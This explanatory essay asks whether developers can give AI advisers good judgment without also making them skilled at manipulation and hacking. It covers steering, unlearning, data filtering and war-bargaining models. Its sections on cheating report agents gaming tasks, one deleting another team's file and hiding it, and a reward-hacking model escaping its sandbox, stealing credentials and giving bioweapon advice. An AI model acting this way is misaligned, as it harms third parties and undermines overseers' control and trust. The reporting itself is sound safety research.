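Researchers can also change a model's character without retraining it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as malice or flattery as directions in a model's internal activity. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a version of the method. To find the vector for "evil", they prompted a model to behave maliciously in some answers and harmlessly in others. Another model checked that each answer was coherent and had the intended character. They then averaged the internal activity during each kind of answer and subtracted:

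v = (average activity in evil answers) − (average activity in harmless answers)

To make the model more or less evil, they changed its activity h while it was writing:

h → h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here v/‖v‖ is the vector scaled to length 1, μ is the usual size of the model's activity, and c is the strength of the push. A negative c pushes the model away from the trait.

A small example shows why adding the vector might not affect skill. Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) in evil answers and (1, 2) in harmless ones. The vector would be the difference, (4, 0), so adding it would change only the first number. If the model's knowledge of truces depended only on the second, that knowledge would stay the same. Real models have thousands of these numbers, and traits can overlap with each other and with skills.

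Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for traits such as evil and flattery at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. They found usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and even these early vectors could steer the finished model. Post-training made the model less evil and less inclined to flatter, mostly at the stage where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but it did not remove the vectors. A well-behaved AI adviser may therefore still contain traits that its developer trained it not to show.

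Feng, Zhao and colleagues (*PERSONA*, 2026) measured how far steering could shift different traits in a small model. They had another model score its answers from 0 to 100.

| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Carelessness was easy to produce, but self-interest, the trait closest to a scheming adviser's, barely changed. Feng and colleagues think this is because it conflicts with the model's safety training. That protection may be weak against someone determined. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the usual method fails to find a trait's direction, researchers can sometimes take a working one from a related model that has had further training. It also found that some traits respond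 to steering much better than others, so developers can't assume that every trait is easy to adjust.

The effect of steering on skill is less certain than its effect on character. Feng and colleagues reported that scores on a test of general knowledge changed by at most one percentage point in three models. But their system adjusted the strength of steering for each question and applied almost none on that test, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of strong steering.

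*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a gentler method, which changes a model's activity only when the model drifts away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. The researchers measured how far the activity normally points in the direction of that character and kept it from falling below a set limit. They tried four limits and chose the one that best balanced reducing harmful behaviour against preserving ability. Since they had to make this trade-off, conduct and skill are probably not completely independent, even if developers can change one much more than the other.

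### Similar ability, different conduct

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, provides evidence that models of similar ability can behave differently. This suggests that conduct is not mostly a by-product of skill. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

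In a test of 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report on the test (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index, but Fable cheated five times as often, even though it had shown better judgment on Epoch's own work. A single scenario could account for that whole difference, because a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4%. The gaps to Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are much larger and harder to dismiss, but those models may also differ more in ability.

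In AISI's tests of hacking skill, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but there is no sign that cheating rose steadily with each new OpenAI model. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

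The choice of task also matters a lot. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of programming tasks. An agent that never cheats on a storage task could still manipulate people. Gray Swan tests separately for flattery and for tricks that steer users, and a minister should care more about those results.

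### Whether good conduct lasts

A model may behave differently in tests than in use if it detects signs that it is being tested. Later training that makes the model more skilled can also undo its good character.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. These were real training tasks, and the researchers consider the experiment a plausible picture of what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

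The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in other ways. In simulated tests of hacking skill, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would score well with the program grading it. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

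These attacks took considerable planning, so the model was still competent even though its conduct had clearly got worse. But it appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader or no reward for misconduct. Similarly, if a developer rewarded the minister's adviser for every vote it won in simulated parliaments, the adviser might learn to win by any available means but still seem honest whenever no vote was at stake.

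To keep models from learning to cheat, Qi and colleagues recommend searching training tasks for loopholes, monitoring what models do during training, and using "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting means telling the model that cheating is acceptable during training, so that it is less likely to learn to cheat where it isn't. They admit that the industry has no general solution, and they expect the problem to get harder as models become more capable.

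Wang and colleagues suggest checking the data used near the end of training especially carefully and monitoring the features linked to bad character. In their experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests at that level. A developer who noticed this could stop training early or retrain the model on good examples. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misconduct to look for, and they warn that light retraining may not repair other kinds.

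All of these measures depend on someone who controls the training and wants the adviser to behave well. A rival with a copy of the weights could train the adviser on a few thousand examples of bad advice, or push it toward a trait its developer had suppressed. The adviser would probably keep most of its knowledge of truces and people. This is why some developers would rather delete a dangerous skill than trust a model not to use it.

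## Removing a skill from a model

If the minister's adviser had never learned to manipulate people, a rival who stole a copy would have to teach it how from scratch. Developers have tried to make models ignorant of subjects such as biology and medicine. They can leave a subject out of the pretraining text, make a finished model forget it, or confine what the model learns about it to parts of the network that they later delete.

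### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models without useful knowledge of biological weapons. For safety, they worked with fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are closely related to such weapons. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software then searched the pretraining text for them. A small classifier can examine the flagged documents, so that the filter doesn't remove a school textbook that happens to mention pathogens. For the pretraining text, however, the researchers removed every flagged document as a precaution, 8.42% of the total.

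Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove one subject, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about the missing subject, and no better than chance in one of the two question formats. The researchers found no loss in performance on unrelated tests.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times as much as was withstood by models protected with the best methods applied after training.

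The filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. When the researchers gave them a scientific abstract and asked about it, they did well, as did the unfiltered models. An AI adviser that was not trained on information about a poison can therefore still explain a page about it.

Removing whole documents is also crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. To get models that knew biology but no medicine, they used it to hide only the medical tokens in each document.

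After this filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Asked about bone cysts, one filtered model replied that they "are a type of bacteria". The largest model also did slightly worse than usual on biology, but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

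Filtering worked better on larger models, though all these models are tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses.

### Making a finished model forget

Filtering means training a new model, which is expensive. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. In a widely used method called RMU, the developer picks a random pattern of internal activity, r, and trains the model to produce it whenever it reads text on the unwanted subject. On all other text, the activity should stay as it was. If h(x) is the model's activity on a text x, and h₀(x) is its activity before unlearning, the training makes this sum as small as possible:

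average of ‖h(x) − r‖² over text to forget + α · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over text to keep

A larger α protects the rest of the model's knowledge but allows more of the unwanted subject to survive.

The model then treats the unwanted subject as noise, but much of its knowledge of the subject seems to remain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested several unlearning methods and found that multi-step questions often recovered more of this knowledge than direct ones. For example, a model that had unlearned the name of the enemy's northern commander might still correctly answer a question about where that commander went to school.

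*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that training on harmless material can also bring the knowledge back. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, a protection they had added after pretraining likewise stopped working quickly, while the filtered models learned nothing new about the missing subject. So a ministry that retrained its adviser on its own archives might unintentionally restore a skill that the developer had tried to remove.

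### Storing a subject where developers can delete it

Gradient routing controls where a model stores what it learns. Normally, the training algorithm uses a gradient to change all the weights in the network after each piece of text. With gradient routing, it changes only some of them when the text is about a chosen subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off so the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles changed the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

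At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. The method slowed general learning by about 5–6%.

It also works well when the labels are imperfect. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, training on the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed that part too.

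In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering the training data.

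When only half the text had labels, turning off the modules removed the subjects more fully than filtering did. With the modules off, the model predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. The 60% is partly due to general skill at English, which is a good deal of what a model needs to predict a virology paper.

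Someone with the model's weights and suitable text can undo all of these removals. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to make that harder by combining filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model was given one step that made it less likely to predict medical text. The following table shows how many tokens of retraining it took for models to predict text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model.

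| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million | not tested |
| Filtering and suppression | not tested | 2.09 million |

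In the medical experiment, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, which is why RMU did slightly better there than filtering alone. The figures for filtering in the two columns differ by a factor of several hundred. The subjects, texts and attacks were all different, and Glarou and Jaggi chose whichever training settings restored the knowledge fastest, so none of these numbers is a general measure of how long a skill stays removed. Suppression was about twenty times as durable as filtering, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

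O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle is finding good text. The collection of text they used for their attacks, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

### Why manipulation is harder to remove than biology

These researchers removed subjects and languages, but none tried to remove persuasion, planning or manipulation. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

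Most of the knowledge that manipulation requires is ordinary knowledge of people. A model can learn from a novel, a history of a royal court or an advice column that flattery lowers people's guard. No list of key terms would filter all such texts out of the training data. Suppose a fact about a virus appears in 200 documents and a lesson about flattery in 10 million. A filter that removes 99% of each would leave two documents about the virus and 100,000 about flattery.

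Developers can remove some skills from a model, as well as facts. Spanish and Lisp programming were both removed fairly cleanly, but Spanish has its own words and Lisp has its own symbols. Manipulation may be harder to remove, because a manipulative speech to parliament uses the same words as an honest one and may even consist of true sentences.

A model can also keep a skill after it forgets the examples it learned from. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on unlearning, uses the term "derived capabilities" for abilities that go beyond the specific texts a model was trained on, such as a general way of reasoning learned from worked examples. For example, a model trained on a thousand hostage negotiations might forget them all and still know when to let the other side talk.

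Rathi and Radford accept that their classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, which isn't always the text that makes a model better at medicine. They suggest measuring how much each piece of text contributes to an ability and removing the pieces that contribute most. This could identify the text that makes a model skilled at manipulation. But an honest adviser would probably need much of the same text, because it also has to predict how listeners will react. Without that ability, the adviser can't tell the minister how the enemy would take a blunt reply, but a user can turn the same ability to manipulation.

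Planning raises the same difficulty. A user can turn any good forecaster into a planner by giving it a goal and running it in a loop, so the developer would have to make a model's forecasts worse to keep it from being useful for planning.

Some of what a manipulator knows does appear in separate texts, such as scripts for telephone fraud, which developers could filter out of the training data. Rathi and Radford also suggest filtering out material about how developers test and monitor AI, which might make it harder for a model to scheme against them. Both seem worth doing, since an honest adviser would lose little. But filtering would remove particular tricks and leave the general skill. Someone could probably also train new tricks in, since post-training has made even small models much more persuasive.

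### An adviser that can't recognise manipulation

Suppose the enemy's letter praises the minister's courage, says the offer expires on Friday, and gives casualty figures that nobody can check. A good adviser would notice the flattery and ask whether the deadline is real, but an adviser with no knowledge of manipulation might just recommend replying before the offer expires.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an ordinary model, but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that an adviser trained without examples of manipulation might notice that a letter was unusual but be unable to tell a bluff from a real ultimatum.

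In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model benefits from training on examples of bad behaviour. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic language.

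The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by changing the models' internal activity as they wrote, much as others do with persona vectors. They scored the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 100. To see whether steering had damaged the model, they also measured its error in predicting ordinary text. Lower is better in both columns.

| Pretraining text and steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
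|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model that scored 2.6 was also noticeably worse at predicting text, so weaker steering gives a better comparison. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict text. Li and colleagues found signs that the model trained on 4chan had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which would make toxicity easier to change without disturbing anything else.

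The benefit depended on the method. After further training on examples of good answers, the model with 10% of its text from 4chan scored 37.6 for toxicity, hardly better than the clean model's 39.3. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the difference was much larger, with scores of 27.5 and 38.9. When more than 10% of the text came from 4chan, steering became less effective again, though the steered models were still less toxic than the clean one.

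Rathi and Radford's results seem to show the opposite. Their model with hidden medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions roughly twice as reliably as an ordinary model, so ignorance made it easier to control. They explain that the model only had to notice words it had hardly been trained on. Toxic remarks mostly use familiar words, so a model has to understand how people use those words to recognize them. Manipulation is much more like toxicity in this respect, so Li and colleagues' experiment is probably the better guide.

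This evidence is still indirect, because abuse is easier to spot than a false deadline. Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it. Training the minister's adviser on examples of manipulation may therefore be worthwhile if it runs on a computer that the developer controls, but may do more harm than good if anyone can download it and switch the steering off.

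### What happened with hacking

The best-documented attempt to hold back a skill in a leading model concerns hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse's (2026) summary of Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a test on the Firefox browser, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

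Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and then combine those into a complete attack.

Outside evidence supports the claim of a jump. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

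This is what you would expect if a dangerous skill can be assembled from useful ones. Anthropic wanted a model that was better at programming, and the model it got was also better at hacking. A developer who wants a model that gives good advice, understands people and can think several steps ahead might also get one that is better at manipulation. The parallel is imperfect because hacking improved abruptly, while larger models have so far been only slightly more persuasive than smaller ones.

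Anthropic then tried to limit hacking skill in Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after Mythos Preview. ITPro quotes the company: during training, "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The AI commentator thezvi summarised Anthropic's reported results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall, but at hacking it was about equal to Opus 4.6 and far behind Mythos Preview.

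So general ability rose while hacking ability stayed roughly the same, which is the pattern that differential development requires. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the effort worked, because Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Mythos Preview in general and might have been a weaker hacker anyway. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a second copy trained without the effort would show whether it made a difference. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests.

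Skill at hacking should be easier to limit than skill at manipulation. Developers can count working exploits, and many of the texts about them are easy to recognise. Nobody has a comparable count of successful manipulations, so developers can't tell whether training has made a model less skilled at manipulation.

### Separating people instead of skills

When developers can't separate two skills inside a model, they can still control who can use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company kept the model from the public and offered it to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before others could attack it.

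In June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that flag some requests as too risky and pass them to a weaker model. Most users therefore still get the stronger model's help with ordinary work.

Modules could make this kind of arrangement cheaper. Roland and colleagues propose that a company run a single network and switch on certain modules, such as virology, only for approved laboratories. They caution that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

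Access rules work better for hacking than for manipulation. A company can check that someone maintains a browser and needs to find its flaws. It is harder to decide who has a legitimate need for an adviser that can outmaneuver a cabinet, since a minister and a political rival would both request access.

Requests for manipulation are also hard to recognise. A speech about the truce can mislead by leaving out an intelligence estimate, and the safeguard may not have access to that estimate. Suppose 1% of requests are for manipulation, and a safeguard catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag 90 requests for manipulation and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the requests it sent to the weaker model would be honest.

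Switching to a weaker model might not hinder manipulators much either, because model size made little difference to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The switch is worthwhile for hacking, where the difference is between two exploits and 181.

None of this protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone can copy it, remove its safeguards and retrain it, and the developer can't recall the copies. If a developer filtered virology out of the training text or deleted a virology module before release, an attacker would need expert material to restore that knowledge. The material needed to restore skill at manipulation is widely available, because any large collection of arguments, sales calls or negotiations would do.

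In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the best open models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If that still holds, restricting access to a closed model that is skilled at manipulation gives everyone else about that long to prepare for an open model with the same skill and no access restrictions.

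## Who gains when AI judgment improves

If developers can't train an AI adviser for good judgment without also making it skilled at planning, persuasion and manipulation, an adviser that makes people wiser will also make them better at getting what they want. The result could still be good overall, because some people who do harm would stop if they saw the consequences clearly. Others already see the consequences and only need help carrying out their plans.

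### A war by mistake and a war by design

Suppose the minister's country and the enemy could divide the border district instead of fighting over it. Each values the whole district at 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. The minister thinks the country has a 75% chance of winning the whole district, so a war looks worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55. The enemy's leaders put their chances at 70%, so to them a war looks worth 50. Neither side will settle for less than it expects to get by fighting. Since 55 and 50 add up to more than 100, no division satisfies both, and they go to war.

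Now suppose both sides get an accurate forecast, which gives the minister's country a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 40 to the minister and 20 to the enemy, so both prefer any division that leaves the minister's country with between 40% and 80% of the district to war. The enemy's leaders want the district as much as before, but they no longer overrate their army.

More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, c₁ and c₂ the costs of war, and V the value of the district. No division satisfies both sides if

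p₁ + p₂ > 1 + (c₁ + c₂)/V

When both sides believe the same forecast, their estimated chances of winning add up to 1, so a deal always exists. They might still fight if neither trusts the other to keep it.

Better forecasts can also lead to war. Suppose the enemy has decided to seize the capital but doesn't know when to strike. The garrison will be weak in one of the next four weeks. An attack in that week gains 100, and an attack in any other week loses 40. A guess is right 25% of the time, so attacking is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 40 = −5 on average, and the enemy holds back. With a forecaster that picks the right week 60% of the time, attacking is worth 44. Any success rate above about 29% would make the attack worthwhile.

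So better advice tends to reduce harm that comes from error and increase harm that comes from intent. Let x be the share of all harm that comes from error. If better advice prevents a fraction a of that harm and increases deliberate harm by a fraction b, total harm falls when

a · x > b · (1 − x)

If advice prevents 30% of the harm from mistakes but increases deliberate harm by 50%, it reduces total harm only if mistakes cause more than 62.5% of all harm to begin with. Both percentages depend on who gets the advice. For example, if the minister and the enemy both have the forecaster, the minister can reinforce the garrison in the week when it would otherwise be weak.

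### Unforced errors

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover, and most of the risk of human extinction, comes from "unforced errors". Nearly all powerful people want to avoid both, but many underestimate the risk. He would more than halve his estimate of the probability of AI takeover if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it.

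This argument doesn't require powerful people to be especially good. Say a country's leaders value building advanced AI first at 100, letting a careful rival build it first at 80, and a loss of control over AI at 0. If they are careful, they have an even chance of being first, and whoever is first has a 5% risk of losing control. If they race, their chance of being first rises to 80%, but their own risk of losing control rises to 30%. The two choices are then worth:

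careful: 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80) = 85.5

racing: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 80 = 71.2

Selfish leaders who know how risky racing is will be careful. If they wrongly think the risk is only 10%, they value racing at 87.2 and race.

Finnveden admits an exception in a footnote to the Forethought essay. Leaders who understand the risk may still race if they think the gap between winning and losing is on the same scale as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. In the example, if they value a rival's victory at only 20, being careful is worth 57 and racing is worth 59.8, so they race. They would stop only if they put the risk of a takeover above about a third. Finnveden is fairly optimistic that countries would find some way to halt such a race if everyone involved put that risk at 20% or more.

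People disagree about whether real races are errors. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that racing sacrifices safety, that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, accurate advice would slow the race. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people often chose the unsafe option even when their private risk could reach 90%. The unsafe option was faster and paid better, so clearer warnings alone might not have changed their choices.

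### Knowledge that serves both sides

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute is much less hopeful. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence, he writes that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons, and he thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger. He expects that an AI excellent at finding truths will also find dangerous ones.

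He also thinks restrictions on such an AI won't last. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal, and success can be checked against the world. Which truths an AI should withhold is a matter of opinion, and armies and open-source developers will decide differently from companies. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. He thinks making people smarter, for example with brain implants, instead of building smarter machines wouldn't help either, because the danger comes from the understanding, whoever has it.

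Nielsen's examples are mostly from physics and biology, and much of what worries him belongs to what Finnveden calls building technology. Political judgment, such as knowing whether a truce will hold, doesn't help anyone make a virus. But Nielsen's point about motives also applies to political advice. He argues that many people want power over others, and that colonial powers often destroyed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were in the way. Harm of this kind isn't a mistake by the person who causes it. For example, a minister could sign the truce while foreseeing exactly what would happen to the people left under occupation.

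A few bad actors may also matter more than a well-meaning majority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious group determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten laboratories could each release something catastrophic, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Advice that cuts each laboratory's chance of error to 1% reduces this to about 10%. But if one of the ten wants a catastrophe, good advice to the other nine makes no difference unless it helps them stop the tenth. Finnveden strongly suspects that powerful people could stop such actors. Nielsen doubts that institutions can keep up, so he wants more work on governance and defence outside the AI companies.

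### Leong's "wisdom explosion"

Chris Leong argues in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (2024) that the people most likely to misuse wise AI are the least likely to want it, build it or know what to do with it. The notes were half of a prize-winning entry in the AI Impacts competition.

Leong expects that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, would end in catastrophe. The technology would spread through open-source work, publication and spying, and attackers need to succeed only once. Everyone would then have to race, which favours people who don't stop to think. He instead proposes a "wisdom explosion", in which each gain in wisdom makes the next one easier. It could take place in a group of cooperating organisations where people and AIs improve each other's judgment.

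Leong suggests that wisdom may need less raw ability than other skills, since the wisest people are not always the cleverest. Small models trained to forecast have beaten much larger ones, which supports him on one part of wisdom, but small models do worse at weighing moral considerations than at listing them. Leong concedes in a footnote that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, made his suggestion less likely by pointing to a greater role for computing power at the time of use. His suggestion also weakens the other premises, because reckless people could easily copy and run a wise model if it were small.

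He expects reckless and malicious people to value wisdom less, especially if they have to choose between wisdom and "shiny, shiny capabilities". But they have to choose only if the two can be separated. If they can't be, someone who buys the AI that plans best also gets good forecasts, which a schemer would want anyway.

Leong also thinks unwise people would struggle to build wise AI, because their own poor judgment would go into it ("garbage in, garbage out"). This seems wrong for forecasting, where software can write questions from old news and score the answers without anyone wise involved. Forethought's essay on automated research reaches a similar conclusion about tools for tracking misinformation. Building such a tool now takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of. As AI takes over the research, computing power will matter more, and irresponsible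 groups can buy that too.

Leong's argument is stronger for moral judgments, because they can't be checked against later events. But this makes good moral judgment hard for responsible developers to train as well, and Leong accepts that wisdom is harder to train than intelligence, which can be trained on problems with known solutions.

Leong thinks that reckless people who got wise AI anyway might not know what to ask it. He admits that a more capable system could suggest the right questions, though they might ignore it. It might also show them their own foolishness, leading them to delete the model, give it to someone more responsible or behave better. This could happen with someone who is careless about risks they don't understand, but it is much less likely with someone who understands the risks and accepts them, like Aristotle's clever bad man. Leong mostly divides people into "responsible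 & wise" and "irresponsible & unwise", though he says the two qualities don't always go together. A patient, well-informed aggressor is irresponsible but not foolish about methods, and has the most to gain from better forecasts.

Leong's remaining argument is that responsible people could use wise AI to win over reckless ones without manipulating them. Akbulut and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because in conversations about policy, a model told not to deceive people changed their minds about as well as one told to manipulate them. Reckless people could use honest arguments too, but they would have to find honest arguments for a bad plan. Leong's case is therefore strongest where the danger is carelessness, and for the kinds of judgment that are hardest to train. He calls his definition of a wisdom explosion "rather vague" and acknowledges that the idea may turn out to be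 incoherent.

### Advisers that rivals can share

In the example of the mistaken war, both sides had to believe the forecast, but each has a reason to distrust a forecast from the other. If the minister could convince the enemy that its chance of winning was only 20%, war would look worthless to the enemy (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0), and the minister could demand the whole district. The enemy's leaders know this, so they will discount any forecast from the minister's office.

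Ben Goldhaber thinks AI advisers could solve this problem. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he imagines advisers that people trust, that deserve this trust because their methods are reliable, and that share enough standards to rely on each other's reasoning. If an intelligence explosion were dangerous, these advisers would tell everyone, and everyone would know that the others had been told. The public might then discover that most people wanted to stop it. Governments tempted to sabotage each other's AI systems would understand the likely results and could seek a verifiable agreement.

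Goldhaber insists that nobody should build these advisers to promote a particular policy, because that would destroy the trust they depend on. He also gives several reasons the plan might fail. The advisers might flatter each user's existing beliefs, or absorb the biases of companies that profit from AI. People might not be able to tell which advisers were truthful, and might hand over too many decisions to them. Trustworthy advisers might also take much longer to build than clever ones.

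In a follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he adds that advice could split people into camps. If everyone hears the same warning, AI development may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each will chase hares if he doubts the other will help. To cooperate, they only need reassurance that the other will too. If some people trust cautious advisers and others trust reckless ones, the game may become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

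Rivals can also learn things that make them more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get ahead. In their model, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut corners when they discover they are close. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of related modelling, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages, but warns against relying heavily on any one model. Better information could likewise help or hurt the minister, because Blackwell's guarantee that it never hurts applies only to someone who decides alone.

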